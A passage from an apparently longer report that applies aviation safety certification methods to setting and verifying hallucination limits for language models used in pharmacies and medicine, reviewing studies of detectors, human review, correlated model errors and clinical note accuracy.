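The industry's planned replacement is narrow. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems. The two standards bodies hoped to publish it in June 2026. The draft covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known right answers, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. Engineers must do a hazard assessment first, and they may not use the standard if the assessment calls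 for anything stricter than level C.

That draft would not cover the pharmacy's chatbot, for two reasons. A wrong maximum dose is hazardous, which corresponds to level B, and the draft excludes that level. Developers also commonly train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own output, and the standards bodies left that method for a later edition.

In the draft, SAE International and EUROCAE describe a deployed model as ordinary software that is either correct or incorrect, yet they also equate safety in machine learning with meeting set performance thresholds and accepting some error. That brings measured error rates back into software assurance, though only for the less dangerous functions.

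European regulators are working on broader rules. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and published a further draft of its guidance in June 2026 (EASA, 2026). EASA sorts AI by its relationship to the human user, from level 0, where AI processes information with no link to decisions, to level 3, where it may act with little or no human intervention in real time. (These levels are separate from the software levels A to E.) The proposal deals with AI that assists people or works alongside them. Unmanned Airspace, a news site, reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves generative AI, which includes language models, for a future extension.

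EASA's principle for software tools is more directly useful. A tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without that check, the tool needs approval at a level that matches the risk. By that principle, a chatbot that drafts answers for a pharmacist to verify needs less evidence than one that answers customers directly, provided the pharmacist actually checks each answer.

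Researchers are still looking for a way to certify machine learning for the most dangerous functions. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) describes continuing uncertainty about how to do so with confidence. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (July 2026) attempts it for a level A system that lines an airplane up with the runway. Its method is a structured argument from stated premises, so it depends on whether a regulator accepts them.

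### Statistical guarantees while the system runs

A developer might avoid some of these problems by limiting errors as the chatbot answers, instead of proving in advance that they are rare. Conformal factuality, a method from 2024, starts with a set of answers in which experts have marked every claim as right or wrong. A program gives each claim a confidence score. The developer finds the threshold at which deleting every claim with a lower score would have left, say, 90 percent of these answers free of false claims, with a small correction for the size of the set. The live system deletes claims that score below this threshold. If new questions come from the same mix as the marked ones, at least 90 percent of the shortened answers should contain no false claims.

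The guarantee is real, but meeting a strict target still takes a lot of testing. For a target of one bad answer in 150,000, the developer needs about 150,000 marked answers before the method can justify keeping any claims. The guarantee also applies only to the average over all questions.

Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, tries to give a separate guarantee for each question. The model answers a customer's question repeatedly, and an automatic checker marks each answer valid or invalid. After each answer, the system calculates a range for the true error rate on that question. If the whole range is below the permitted rate, the system generates one more answer and shows it to the customer. If the whole range is above it, or the system reaches its limit on attempts, it refuses to answer.

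After n attempts, the range extends on either side of the observed error rate by:

√( ln(2 × log₂(2n) ÷ δ) ÷ (2n) )

Here δ is the accepted chance of a wrong decision, which Mohandas sets at 5 percent. This confidence interval is wide enough to remain valid whenever the system stops. An ordinary one would be too narrow, because the system checks the results after each attempt and stops when they are favorable.

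Mohandas tested the method with Llama 3.3, an older open model, allowing a 40 percent error rate and at most 40 attempts per question. The method accepted answers to all the easy questions, half of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, which included questions about future events. The reported error rate among accepted answers was zero, but the guarantee would have allowed two wrong answers in five.

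The reported numbers of attempts also don't fit the formula. Even with no errors, the range doesn't fall below 40 percent until the 17th attempt, yet Mohandas reports an average of 9.3 attempts for the easy questions. The experiments may have used a looser bound than the one in the paper, in which case the stated guarantee doesn't cover them.

The method becomes impractical at much lower rates. For a permitted rate of one in 1,000, the formula requires about 3.4 million error-free answers to a single customer's question, and for the wrong-dose ceiling it requires about 82 billion. The numbers are so high because making the permitted rate ten times lower requires about 100 times as many answers, compared with ten times as many under the 3 ÷ n rule. A tighter formula would help, but even the 3 ÷ n rule would require 450,000 answers each time someone asked about a painkiller.

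Mohandas also proposes a version that counts only errors above a chosen severity, which is similar to aviation's severity classes. It needs just as many answers, and the checker must also be able to judge how severe each error is.

The guarantee depends on how reliable that checker is. If the model always gives the same wrong dose and the checker always accepts it, the system will certify the answer with high confidence. If the checker is reliable, it seems safer to show the customer an answer that has already passed than to generate a new, unchecked one. Mohandas acknowledges that automatic checkers may be imperfect, and that the guarantee fails if the repeated answers are not independent, for instance because the model chooses its words with little randomness.

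Conformal factuality relies on new questions resembling the marked ones. If a flu outbreak brings in many parents asking about children's doses, the 90 percent figure no longer holds, and nothing in the method would alert the pharmacy. Chance-constrained inference evaluates each question as it arrives, so a new mix of questions doesn't invalidate it. It can still fail if the facts change and the checker relies on an outdated leaflet.

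## Hallucinations that nobody notices

If the pharmacy's checker relies on an outdated leaflet, it can approve a wrong dose without anyone noticing. Other people may act on the error until someone happens to find it. Aviation has a separate rule for failures that stay hidden like this.

### Latent failures on an airplane

A latent failure is one that nobody has noticed. For example, a standby hydraulic pump might seize in March, and the crew might learn of it only when the main pump fails in June. The airplane would have flown for three months without the backup included in its safety calculation.

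The FAA is most concerned with latent failures that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic failure condition. A manufacturer must eliminate these as far as is practical, usually by adding a monitor that alerts the crew. If it can't eliminate one, it must limit how long the failure can stay hidden. The FAA prefers automatic tests, such as one that runs whenever the system powers up, to inspections at long intervals. The usual limit is:

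failure rate × exposure time ≤ 1/1000

The exposure time is the period between two checks that confirm the part works. If the standby pump fails once in 100,000 hours on average, a check every 100 hours just meets the limit. With a check every 1,000 hours, the chance of a hidden failure would reach 1 percent, ten times the limit.

Some checks are exceptions because they would require mechanics to do complicated work on the airplane between flights, and a mistake might leave it less safe than before. The manufacturer may leave these checks to a maintenance shop, but it must still keep the exposure time as short as it can.

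Stricter rules apply when two failures are enough to cause a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that adding another monitor or backup is impractical, and then limit the risk from each failure. In the FAA's example, the hidden failure has a one in 1,000 chance of being present, and the remaining part fails once in a million flight hours. The probability of a catastrophe is:

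10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

If the remaining part fails ten times as often, the hidden failure must be ten times less likely to be present.

### False statements in a record

Suppose the pharmacy also uses a language model to write a note of each consultation and files it in the customer's medication record. In one note, the model writes "no known allergies" about a customer who is allergic to penicillin. The false note is a latent failure, with no effect until a doctor reads the record before prescribing an antibiotic, perhaps two years later.

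Suppose 1.5 percent of the notes contain a false statement. (The review *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a rate of 1.47 percent for clinical notes, but that is a share of sentences, so the rate per note would be higher.) If nobody checks the notes, the chance that ten of them contain at least one false statement is:

1 − (1 − 0.015)^10 ≈ 0.14, or 14 percent

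An airline can meet the 1/1000 limit by checking the pump more often, but the pharmacy can't meet it by checking its records more often, because a single unchecked note already has a 1.5 percent chance of being false, 15 times the limit. The pharmacy has to check each note before filing it. That check must catch about 93 percent of false notes to bring one note within the limit, and 99.3 percent to bring a record of ten notes within it.

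The other half of aviation's calculation, the low chance of a second failure, is little help to the pharmacy. An airplane with a hidden failure is still fairly safe because the remaining part fails only once in a million hours. The false allergy note becomes dangerous as soon as a doctor prescribes penicillin, which doctors do all the time. The FAA usually has engineers assign a probability of 1 to conditions the airplane is designed to meet, such as flying in cloud. Prescriptions are just as ordinary for a medication record, so nearly all the safety has to come from keeping the note correct.

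Replacing the pump ends the exposure, but correcting a false note may not, because copies may remain in a referral letter, a hospital's system and an insurer's file. If another language model then summarizes the hospital's file, it will repeat "no known allergies", and a checker that compares the summary with the file will find no error.

*The Invisible Ripple Effect* (Haber, 2026) describes how hallucinations spread in several professions. Invented legal precedents can pass from a lawyer's brief into a firm's collection of old briefs and then into court opinions, and invented references can pass from one academic article to the next. Each reuse makes the error look more legitimate. These errors are harder to trace to someone who can correct them than ordinary professional mistakes are.

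Haber's opening examples are better evidence that fabrications get published than that they spread. They include a May 2025 White House health report with invented sources and an article that the journal *PLOS ONE* retracted because nobody could verify 18 of its references. The clearest example of errors spreading is a group of AI-written personal finance articles that contained mathematical mistakes and also ran on a sister website. Haber also contends that hallucinations become more frequent as models improve, but Fan and colleagues later found that GPT-5.2 hallucinated less often than GPT-5. More plausibly, better writing makes the remaining errors harder to spot.

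Haber wants regulators to interrupt the spread of errors as well as prevent individual ones, for instance by intercepting flawed output before professionals adopt it and by correcting decisions that relied on it. The pharmacy could mark each note that a model wrote and log where it sent the note, so that it could send any correction to the same places.

### Automatic detectors

An automatic detector could check every note before it is filed. *HalluPeer* (2026) tested several detectors on real peer reviews, the reports in which scientists assess each other's papers. Experts had identified 20 hallucinations in these reviews. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 caught 17, with a false alarm rate of 0.3 percent. Qwen3-32B, an open model that the researchers had trained further for this task, caught all 20, but its false alarm rate was 22.1 percent.

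The table applies these rates to 10,000 pharmacy notes, of which 150 are false. The numbers are only illustrative, because a detector could perform quite differently on pharmacy notes.

| Detector | Hallucinations caught | False alarm rate | False notes missed | Correct notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% | 0.3% | 23 | 30 |
| Qwen3-32B with extra training | 100% | 22.1% | 0 | 2,177 |
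| Qwen3-32B without extra training | 95% | 29.5% | 8 | 2,906 |

With Claude, the pharmacy would still file about one false note in 440, more than twice the limit. With the specially trained Qwen, it would file none, but someone would have to check almost a quarter of all notes, and about 15 of every 16 flagged notes would be correct. *HalluPeer* suggests using such a detector to narrow down the material, then leaving the final decision to a person or a stronger model.

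Twenty hallucinations are too few to show how reliable a detector is. By the same statistics as for error-free answers, a detector that catches all 20 could still miss 14 percent of hallucinations in general. To show that it catches at least 93 percent, a tester would need about 45 hallucinations and no misses.

Researchers can build larger tests for computer code because they can check whether code is correct by running it. *Delulu* (2026) had eight models judge a correct and a hallucinated version of each of 1,951 pieces of code. The models' ability to catch errors varied widely. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, was right about both versions 92.1 percent of the time, while OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini was right about both 52.3 percent of the time.

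Some detectors instead look for signs that the model was unsure, such as conflicting answers when it gets the same question several times. They are likely to miss confident errors. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, measured how nine chat models divided probability among possible next words as they began an answer. In 16 to 47 percent of wrong answers, depending on the model, at least a fifth of the probability was on the opening of the right answer. That percentage rose with model size.

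The paper's subtitle says that larger models go wrong "despite knowing the answer", which is probably too strong. In about four-fifths of these cases, the model began correctly and then made a mistake, for instance by writing "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" doesn't show that the model knew the surname.

The results are more convincing for cases where the opening word was already wrong. The average probability the model gave that word rose from 31 percent in the smallest Qwen model to 57 percent in the largest, but stayed at about 30 percent in versions not trained to follow instructions. Yeom and colleagues conclude that this training makes models more confident in their answers, right or wrong. If so, a detector that relies on signs of uncertainty will find fewer of them in larger chat models, although the largest ones in the study date from 2024.

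In aviation, how reliable a warning system must be depends on the harm it is supposed to prevent. If a failure would be catastrophic without a warning, the FAA requires the combination of that failure and a failed warning to be extremely improbable. The agency also treats the loss of the warning as a failure condition in its own right, normally a major one, and has engineers assess false alarms.

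By that standard, a detector that catches half of the errors might be good enough for questions about opening hours, but questions about maximum doses need a far better one. If the chatbot gets one dose in 1,000 wrong and the ceiling is one in 150,000, the detector can miss only one wrong dose in 150. To show that it meets this limit, a tester would have to plant about 450 wrong doses, and the detector would have to catch them all. The pharmacy would also need to know when the detector has stopped working, and the chatbot should probably stop answering dose questions until it is running again.

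### Assumed pilot response and the 737 MAX

Many developers rely on a professional to catch what the software misses. Aviation manufacturers may rely on pilots in a similar way if specialists judge that the crew would recognize the problem and respond in time. The response must not require exceptional skill or overload the crew. The FAA also wants the manufacturer to verify that the system gives the crew a sign of the problem, and the manufacturer may have to confirm the specialists' judgment in a simulator.

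If the crew's expected response passes this review, the safety analysis assumes that the crew will respond that way. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system. The analysis can't include a 90% chance of a correct response, because the FAA doesn't assign probabilities to crew errors. A pharmacist's review of a fluent but false note would have trouble meeting these conditions, since nothing in the note indicates a problem.

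Boeing's 737 MAX is the best-known case of a severity class that depended on an assumption about pilots. Its flight-control software, MCAS, could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail, and it took readings from a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing classed an unintended activation in normal flight as major because it assumed pilots would recognize and counter it within about four seconds.

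In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from that sensor repeatedly activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight and an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Both crashed, and 346 people died. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the nose-down movement in a simulator, but had not simulated the sensor failure that would cause it. Those pilots therefore didn't face the other alarms that the failure set off in the real cockpits.

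The assumption about pilots affected the design as well as the paperwork. If Boeing had classed the failure condition as catastrophic, it could not have justified relying on one sensor. Congress passed a law in 2020 in response to the crashes. Following that law, the FAA emphasizes in its current circular that manufacturers should clearly document certain failure modes and pilots' response times to them.

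The pharmacy would make a similar mistake if it classed a wrong dose as minor because "the pharmacist will catch it" and then tested that assumption on a pharmacist in a quiet room who had been told to look for errors. A fairer test would include a line of customers and a ringing telephone, and the pharmacist wouldn't know which notes were false.

### Experiments with human reviewers

Several experiments have measured how well professionals catch errors in AI output, and most of the results are discouraging. In one, 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-written draft replies to 18 messages from fictional patients. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or left out something important. According to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with each error, and doctors sent 35 to 45 percent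 of the faulty drafts unedited. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that all but one doctor sent at least one reply with an error. Even so, 75 percent of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

If a pharmacist missed false notes as often as those doctors missed faulty drafts, review would lower the rate of false notes only from 1.5 percent to about 1 percent, still ten times the latent failure limit. The earlier ceiling was based on the assumption that customers miss 30 percent of wrong doses, which looks optimistic given that trained doctors missed more than twice that share of errors. However, a wrong number may be easier to notice than some of the errors in the drafts.

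Experience only partly protects people from being misled by an AI's wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with what they believed was an AI's advice. The advice was right for the first ten images, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of the images correctly when the advice was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent. According to the review, the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how people respond to advice they believe comes from an AI rather than how they use a real product.

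Training doctors to use AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 doctors who, according to the medical research digest NEJM Clinician, had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT's advice or ignore it. Some were given sound advice, and others were given advice with serious errors inserted. Those given the flawed advice scored significantly lower. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

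System design can reduce over-reliance. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), on cases where the AI was inaccurate, clinicians were right 63 percent of the time without AI and 53 percent of the time with it. When the AI withheld its uncertain predictions, their accuracy rose to 62 percent, but they also missed more of the patients' conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favorably. The pharmacy should therefore make rejecting a note at least as easy as accepting it.

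The best evidence for human review comes from a small randomized trial at Kyoto University Hospital. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, had 17 doctors in the eye department write discharge summaries and referral letters for six simulated patients. Eight edited AI drafts and nine wrote from scratch. Specialists who didn't know who had written what then scored the documents out of ten.

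| Document | AI draft, unedited | Doctor alone | AI draft, edited by a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 6.0 | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| Referral letter | 5.3 | 6.8 | 8.0 |

The advantage of edited drafts over documents doctors wrote alone was statistically significant for the letters but not, in the main analysis, for the summaries. Only one specialist scored each document. The trial also conflicts less with the other experiments than it seems to, because an overall score rewards completeness and good wording, and a doctor could improve a draft considerably on those while leaving in a false statement. Takayama and colleagues didn't plant errors and count how many the doctors caught.

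Real reviewers may also do worse than those in the experiments because they encounter errors less often. About a fifth of the draft messages and nearly a third of the later mammograms came with errors. A pharmacist would see only one false note in 67 and could easily go a whole morning without a reminder that the notes can be wrong.

### Common cause

The pharmacy could also have a detector check each answer before the customer sees it. Suppose the detector catches 90 percent of the wrong doses that customers would otherwise miss. The chatbot could then make ten times as many errors without causing more harm, so the ceiling could rise from one in 150,000 to one in 15,000.

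But a detector that catches 90 percent of all wrong doses may catch a smaller share of those that customers miss. Suppose there are 1,000 wrong doses, of which customers would notice 700 and miss 300. If the detector catches all 700 that customers would notice and 200 of the 300 they would miss, its overall catch rate is 90 percent. The number of unnoticed errors falls only from 300 to 100, which justifies raising the ceiling threefold rather than tenfold.

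A common cause, such as the failure of a power supply that two backups share, defeats several safeguards at once. The FAA warns of events that could disable both a system and its safeguard, and its examples include a failed sensor that supplies data to several systems. An outdated leaflet has the same effect if both the chatbot and its detector rely on it. Two models can also share a mistake because they learned it from the same websites.

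Software engineers encountered this problem long before language models existed. Some hoped to make software extremely reliable by having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, work through an example with three versions, each of which fails once in a million inputs. A majority vote goes wrong when at least two fail on the same input. If the versions fail independently, the probability is:

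3 × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 3 × 10⁻¹² per input

With one input per second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours if the three versions fail independently. If they don't, it could fail as often as once in 100 hours. Knowing how reliable each version is gives almost no indication of which figure is closer to the truth.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs each. The versions failed on an average of seven inputs in 10,000, and they failed together far more often than independent programs would have. Butler and Finelli report that other researchers confirmed the result. Apparently, separate teams can find the same parts of a problem difficult.

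Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on three sets of data, the largest covering 349 models. Pairs of models often chose the same wrong answer, and more accurate models did so more often. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them. A developer who uses the best available model to check another very good one may therefore miss the mistakes that both models make.

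*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found much the same in a legal test. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. Shared errors probably explain much of the vote's poor result, because if 15 models were each right only 70 percent of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 95 percent of the time. Part of the gap between the vote and the best model could also come from weaker models outvoting the best one.

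Other evidence that models share errors is weaker than it looks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models' errors on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because an unexpected event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and several Claude models shared some confident errors on hard science questions, but compared them on only 46 questions.

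Checkers can also miss the same errors because each is bad at the task. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) showed almost 100,000 fabricated pieces of code to three small OpenAI models, which were fooled 78 percent of the time on average. The published figures imply that about 55 percent of the fabrications fooled all three models. If the models' errors had been independent, about 47 percent would have, so correlation made a bad result only somewhat worse. The models had the most trouble with invented names of software packages, which they couldn't verify without looking them up, and 83.5 percent of these names fooled all three.

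Looking names up in an official list would catch most of those invented ones, and the list is unlikely to contain the same errors as a language model. For the same reason, a database of maximum doses is a better check on the chatbot than a second chatbot, as long as someone keeps the database up to date. Human reviewers can also be more independent if they write down their own answer before seeing the model's. A pharmacist who writes down the maximum dose first can't be swayed by the chatbot's figure, but doing so takes up most of the time the chatbot was supposed to save.

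The pharmacy can't establish that the chatbot and the detector fail independently just by testing each one separately. Butler and Finelli imagine two versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they instead failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

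The developer could avoid proving independence by testing the chatbot and the detector together and counting the wrong doses that get past both. For a ceiling of one in 150,000, this takes 450,000 answers without such an error, as many as for a chatbot with no detector.

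## Medical uses

Aviation's method should fit medicine better than most fields, because manufacturers of medical devices already grade hazards by severity and likelihood. According to the MHRA, British law requires them to manage risk throughout a product's life, and they typically follow standards such as ISO 14971 to do so. A regulator could therefore add limits on hallucination to this existing system. Measuring hallucination would be harder, because most studies of it in medicine are far too small to test a strict limit.

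### Four failure conditions

Suppose a family doctor tells a patient to stop taking a blood thinner, and the language model that writes the visit note records "continue". Another doctor might renew the prescription, and the patient could bleed to death. This false entry is a latent failure that could seriously injure or kill one person, so it belongs in the hazardous class.

A wrong treatment recommendation can be just as harmful. Some strokes come from a clot and others from bleeding in the brain, and a drug that dissolves clots can kill a patient who is bleeding. False reassurance is hazardous too. If a chatbot tells someone with severe abdominal pain that it's safe to wait until Monday, that person has little reason to ask anyone else, whereas a doctor may question a bad recommendation.

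An administrative error, such as the wrong date in a reminder for a routine check-up, is usually minor. The same error in a reminder for a suspected cancer appointment could delay treatment by months, so it must be listed separately, in the hazardous class.

### The CREOLA study of visit notes

The 1.47 percent hallucination rate mentioned earlier for clinical notes comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They built CREOLA, a platform on which doctors mark errors in AI-written notes, and they believe their manual evaluation of such notes is the largest. All worked for Tortus AI, and their initial prompts came from the company's product.

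The study included 18 experiments with 25 consultations each, mostly mock primary care visits, producing 450 pairs of transcripts and notes. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote most of the notes. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript. They marked unsupported sentences in the note as hallucinations and relevant transcript sentences missing from the note as omissions. They called an error "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

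| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in notes | 49,590 in transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm, because a larger share of hallucinations are major. That is true per error, but the notes had more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. A limit on hallucinations alone would therefore miss most of the errors that could change a patient's care.

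The figure of 1.47 percent also understates how many notes are affected, because it is a rate per sentence and the average note has 29 sentences. If errors occurred independently in each sentence, about 35 percent of notes would contain a hallucination and 17 percent a major one. Clustering would lower both figures, but the earlier assumption that 1.5 percent of the pharmacy's notes contain a false statement still looks very optimistic for a model like GPT-4.

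The 1.47 percent figure also combines results from 18 different experiments, so it isn't the rate for any particular system. In one experiment, clinicians wrote the notes themselves, and in another, the model tried to repair a deliberately bad note. In a third, the model first broke each transcript into separate facts, which made its notes much worse. That experiment produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations and 25 of the 84 major ones.

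The two best versions did far better. Across 25 notes, one made one major hallucination and ten major omissions, while the other made two major hallucinations and no major omissions. Asgari and colleagues describe this as better than human performance, citing an earlier study in which human-written notes averaged one error and four omissions. But in their own comparison, the clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the AI's and fewer omissions.

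The best versions would probably do worse on new consultations, because the developers had refined their prompts by comparing versions on the same transcripts. The sample is also so small that, even in a fair test, one faulty note in 25 would be compatible with a true rate of almost 18 percent.

### CREOLA's risk matrix

CREOLA scores each risk by combining the likelihood of an error with the harm it could cause. The table condenses CREOLA's scale of harm.

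| Level | One patient | Several patients |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | (not used) | Death or permanent life-changing incapacity |
| Major | Death or permanent life-changing incapacity | Severe injury with recovery expected soon, or severe psychological trauma |
| Considerable | Severe injury with recovery expected soon, or severe psychological trauma | Lasting minor injury, or significant psychological trauma |
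| Significant | Lasting minor injury, or significant psychological trauma | Brief minor injury, upset or inconvenience |
| Minor | Brief minor injury, upset or inconvenience | (not used) |

This scale suits medicine better than aviation's does because it includes psychological harm and assigns a higher severity level when an error affects several patients. It rates a single death as "major", which corresponds to aviation's "hazardous" class.

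The likelihood scale is much less useful. Its five bands are very low (under 1 percent), low (1 to 10), medium (10 to 60), high (60 to 90) and very high (over 90). All of aviation's numerical limits would fall in the lowest band, where a fatal error in one note in 200 would get the same rating as one in a billion.

Asgari and colleagues also convert the bands into errors per 25 notes, and mistakenly equate 1 percent with 0.5 errors in 25, which is 2 percent. This changes little in practice, because error counts are whole numbers and the lowest band means that the reviewers found none. But by the 3 ÷ n rule, finding no errors in 25 notes is compatible with a true rate of about 12 percent. An error in CREOLA's "very low" band could therefore belong two bands higher.

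### Answers to patients

Newer models hallucinate less, though how much less depends on the model and the questions. *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information* (Jiang, Sun and Chen, 2026) tested five models in April 2026 on 24 questions about acute pancreatitis, a sudden inflammation of the pancreas that can become life-threatening. Two specialists who didn't know which model had written which answer graded any hallucinations as low, moderate or high in severity, and a third settled disagreements.

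| Model | Answers with a hallucination | Severity | Highest true rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0 of 24 | None | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 24 | 1 low | 18% |
| Grok 4.3 | 1 of 24 | 1 low | 18% |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 5 of 24 | 5 low | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9 of 24 | 5 low, 4 moderate | 56% |

The test was large enough to distinguish GPT-5.4 from DeepSeek but not from Gemini or Grok. The last column, which isn't from the study, shows how little 24 answers can rule out. The specialists' judgments add uncertainty, because their initial agreement on whether an answer contained a hallucination was 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

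GPT-5.4 was the only chatbot without a recorded hallucination, but it also had the lowest average score on DISCERN, a standard measure of the quality of health information for patients. Grok had the highest, so a hospital that chose a chatbot by its DISCERN score would have picked Grok over GPT-5.4.

Jiang and colleagues separately judged whether an answer could mislead a patient into unsafe behavior, such as delaying urgent care. They found a risk in seven of the 120 answers and rated all seven low. That is encouraging, but only about five of the 24 questions covered when to seek medical help or how to recognize worsening illness, the topics where false reassurance is most likely. Five safe answers from one model are compatible with a failure rate of 45 percent on such questions.

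Cao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis*, tested more recent models, including ChatGPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on a disease that destroys the hip joint. They asked six models the same 36 questions in English and Chinese, with web search available, and collected the answers by August 2026. Eight of the 432 answers (1.9 percent) contained a hallucination. No model had more than two in either language, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had none in its 72 answers.

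Another 24 ratings were for minor omissions of safety information, and the specialists found nothing more serious. ChatGPT and Claude each made one such omission in English and five in Chinese. These numbers are too small to show that language caused the difference, but they are a good reason to test a chatbot in every language that patients use with it.

The six models gave 432 answers without a serious safety problem, which puts the rate of such problems below about one in 144. Each model gave only 72 answers, so the bound for any one model is one in 24. These estimates are generous because the models all answered the same questions.

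Many studies don't count hallucinations. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer’s disease* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of language models for Alzheimer's disease and milder cognitive impairment. Only two measured hallucination, and none followed a model's use in actual care. One of the two found no fabricated answers to 60 questions from caregivers, but with so few questions, the true rate could still be 5 percent.

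Measured hallucination rates vary widely. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies with rates from 1.47 to 61.6 percent. Only one of the 30 studies analyzed the risk to patients.

### Stroke treatment

A hallucination in a treatment recommendation doesn't always lead to the wrong treatment. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured hallucinations and wrong treatments separately in *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, using 1,937 hospital cases and 144 published case reports, most of them strokes caused by clots. The models had to choose among clot-dissolving drugs, surgical removal of the clot, standard medical treatment, and a finding that the patient had a different condition.

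The researchers tested each model alone and then within a framework that summarized the case, led the model through steps from clinical guidelines, and restricted it to those four choices. On average, the framework reduced the share of cases with a hallucination from 33.6 to 20.6 percent and the share with an omission from 38.5 to 24.5 percent. The best system, which used the now-old model DeepSeek-R1, hallucinated in 10.9 percent of cases and chose the right treatment in 83.0 percent. Yan and colleagues think such error rates "may be acceptable for decision support use", but don't propose a limit.

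Twelve doctors then made treatment decisions for 161 new patients, some with DeepSeek-R1's advice and some without. They were right 73.1 percent of the time on their own and 88.6 percent with the advice. Less experienced doctors and nonspecialists gained the most. It is unclear how many doctors assessed each patient. Yan and colleagues write that only one did, but their confidence interval is much too narrow for 161 decisions. It would fit about 1,900 decisions, which is roughly the total if all 12 doctors had assessed every patient.

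If the results hold, a system that hallucinated in about one case in nine helped doctors reduce wrong decisions from 26.9 to 11.4 percent. A strict ceiling on hallucinations would have prevented that improvement. This is a practical reason to limit the failure condition (a wrong decision) instead of the fault (a hallucination).

### The British regulator's workshop

In February 2025, the MHRA held a workshop on hallucinations with clinicians, companies, researchers and other health bodies. The agency says its account, which also covers the SmartGuideline test, is not official policy. Participants proposed that regulators define acceptable hallucination levels, for example as a percentage, before they approve a product, and then monitor whether the product's rate changes in use. They did not suggest any numbers.

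They also pointed out that current risk frameworks leave out how well users can detect hallucinations. This is the probability u in the earlier formula for a ceiling, and one of the formula's least certain inputs.

Some participants proposed dividing medical uses of AI into three zones. In "No-Go Areas", where errors could have severe consequences, AI should not work without human oversight. "Caution Zones" include clinical notes and summaries, which people should monitor closely. "Safe Zones" include administrative support, help with clinical research, and patient engagement.

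The zones are easy to understand, but like a single tier for all of medicine, they group together tasks with different risks. "Patient engagement" could mean a birthday greeting from the clinic or an answer about chest pain. Administrative support is usually safe, but it includes scheduling appointments for suspected cancer. A regulator could keep the zones as a rough first sort, then move a product to a stricter zone if its hazard assessment contains a hazardous failure condition.

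The MHRA included recommendations from the workshop in its later pilot report. It also plans to use the findings in the work of the National AI Commission, which it expects will help establish a regulatory framework for AI in healthcare.

### Comparison with doctors

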